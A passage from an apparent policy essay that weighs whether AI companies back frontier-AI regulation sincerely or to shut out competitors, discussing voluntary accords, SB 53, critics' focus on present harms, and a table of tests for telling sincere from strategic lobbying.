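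The accord does not control what Congress does, though. The FRONTIER Act already contained similar ideas in July, two months before the companies signed. AI Central itself points out that the accord asks for less than the signatories had publicly demanded. Because it is voluntary, it imposes no costs on anyone outside the group. For now it is more likely to weaken regulation, by giving legislators a reason to wait, than to keep competitors out. It could eventually do both if Congress waited and then adopted the companies' standards as law.

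### A bad motive and a bad rule

Suppose a restaurant chain campaigns for stricter kitchen inspections in the hope of closing the food stalls outside. The city should still keep the inspections if they prevent enough food poisoning to justify their cost. Kahn makes a similar point about San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete despite facing more regulation than AI companies do. Large chains probably comply more easily, but their customers are better off with food safety rules.

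Sincere supporters of regulation can also propose harmful rules. A researcher who fears biological weapons might want a licence for every large model, and the licence might shut out good competitors without stopping any attack. Legislators should therefore ask what harm a proposal would prevent, what burdens it would impose, and whether a less burdensome rule would prevent the same harm.

Motives still matter because they suggest which parts of a bill to examine. A company that wants to exclude competitors can do so through a definition, a threshold or the choice of auditor, even when the bill's stated purpose is admirable. Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to read those clauses closely, but not to reject the whole bill.

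R Street would rely on competing private bodies, insurers and voluntary standards, because companies would then have less state power to use against rivals. But large developers can dominate private standards too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, and if customers and insurers began to require its approval, it could exclude a small company without any law.

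### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Critics also charge that companies talk about catastrophes to draw attention away from the harms their products already cause. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers. They wanted regulation to address the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Companies could gain from a focus on future dangers, because a law about future weapons may require less of them today than a law about discrimination or copyright.

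Some frontier laws leave out harms such as discrimination. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk concerns mass casualties and very large financial losses, so it would not include a hiring tool that rejects thousands of qualified applicants because of their race. During drafting, the EU's code of practice also lost its requirement to assess large-scale discrimination.

The charge fits legislators' overall record less well. By an industry association's count, 131 state AI bills became law in 2025, and only two of the three state frontier safety laws date from that year, so legislators evidently dealt with other subjects too. Public opinion also does not seem to work as the critics fear. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no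 less worried about immediate harms. However, the participants were members of the public, and a legislative committee with time for only one bill may have to choose between the two concerns.

Many people who worry about catastrophe have no product to protect. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis also signed the statement. Independent support does not prove that the danger is large, but it makes it hard to claim that companies invented it. A company can share the concern sincerely and still benefit when it draws attention away from other subjects. Legislators can address both discrimination and biological weapons, so a critic who wants action on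 discrimination does not need to show that worries about biological weapons are insincere.

### Evidence that would separate sincere from strategic advocacy

Public statements cannot show whether a company supports regulation to improve safety or to strengthen its market position, because it would make the same statements either way. Its behavior should depend on its motive when a rule would serve only one of those aims.

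| Test | A sincere company would | A company seeking a barrier would |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators exempt small, low-risk developers | Accept the exemption | Try to narrow it |
| A fee rises with revenue and pays for small firms' tests | Support it, or object only to the details | Prefer the same bill for everyone |
| A public body chooses the auditors | Accept it | Insist on choosing its own |
| The bill fails | Keep the safeguard if it works alone | Drop it once rivals are free of it |

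Judged by their public statements, OpenAI and Anthropic pass the first test. The last test is harder to interpret, because even a sincere company may drop a burdensome safeguard if it believes that stopping alone does no good. Anthropic gave this reason for withdrawing its pledge to pause.

Company staff's private remarks, made without customers or legislators listening, would be better evidence. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 partly because, he said, the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about their beliefs, many employees are sincere, but they may not decide what the company's lobbyists request.

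Lobbyists' edits to draft bills would show whether a company privately asked for lower thresholds or tighter limits on open models while publicly defending start-ups. Internal forecasts of how a law would affect competitors would reveal even more, especially if executives used them to choose which bills to support. The FTC can demand such documents in its investigation, though the public may see them only if the agency brings a case.
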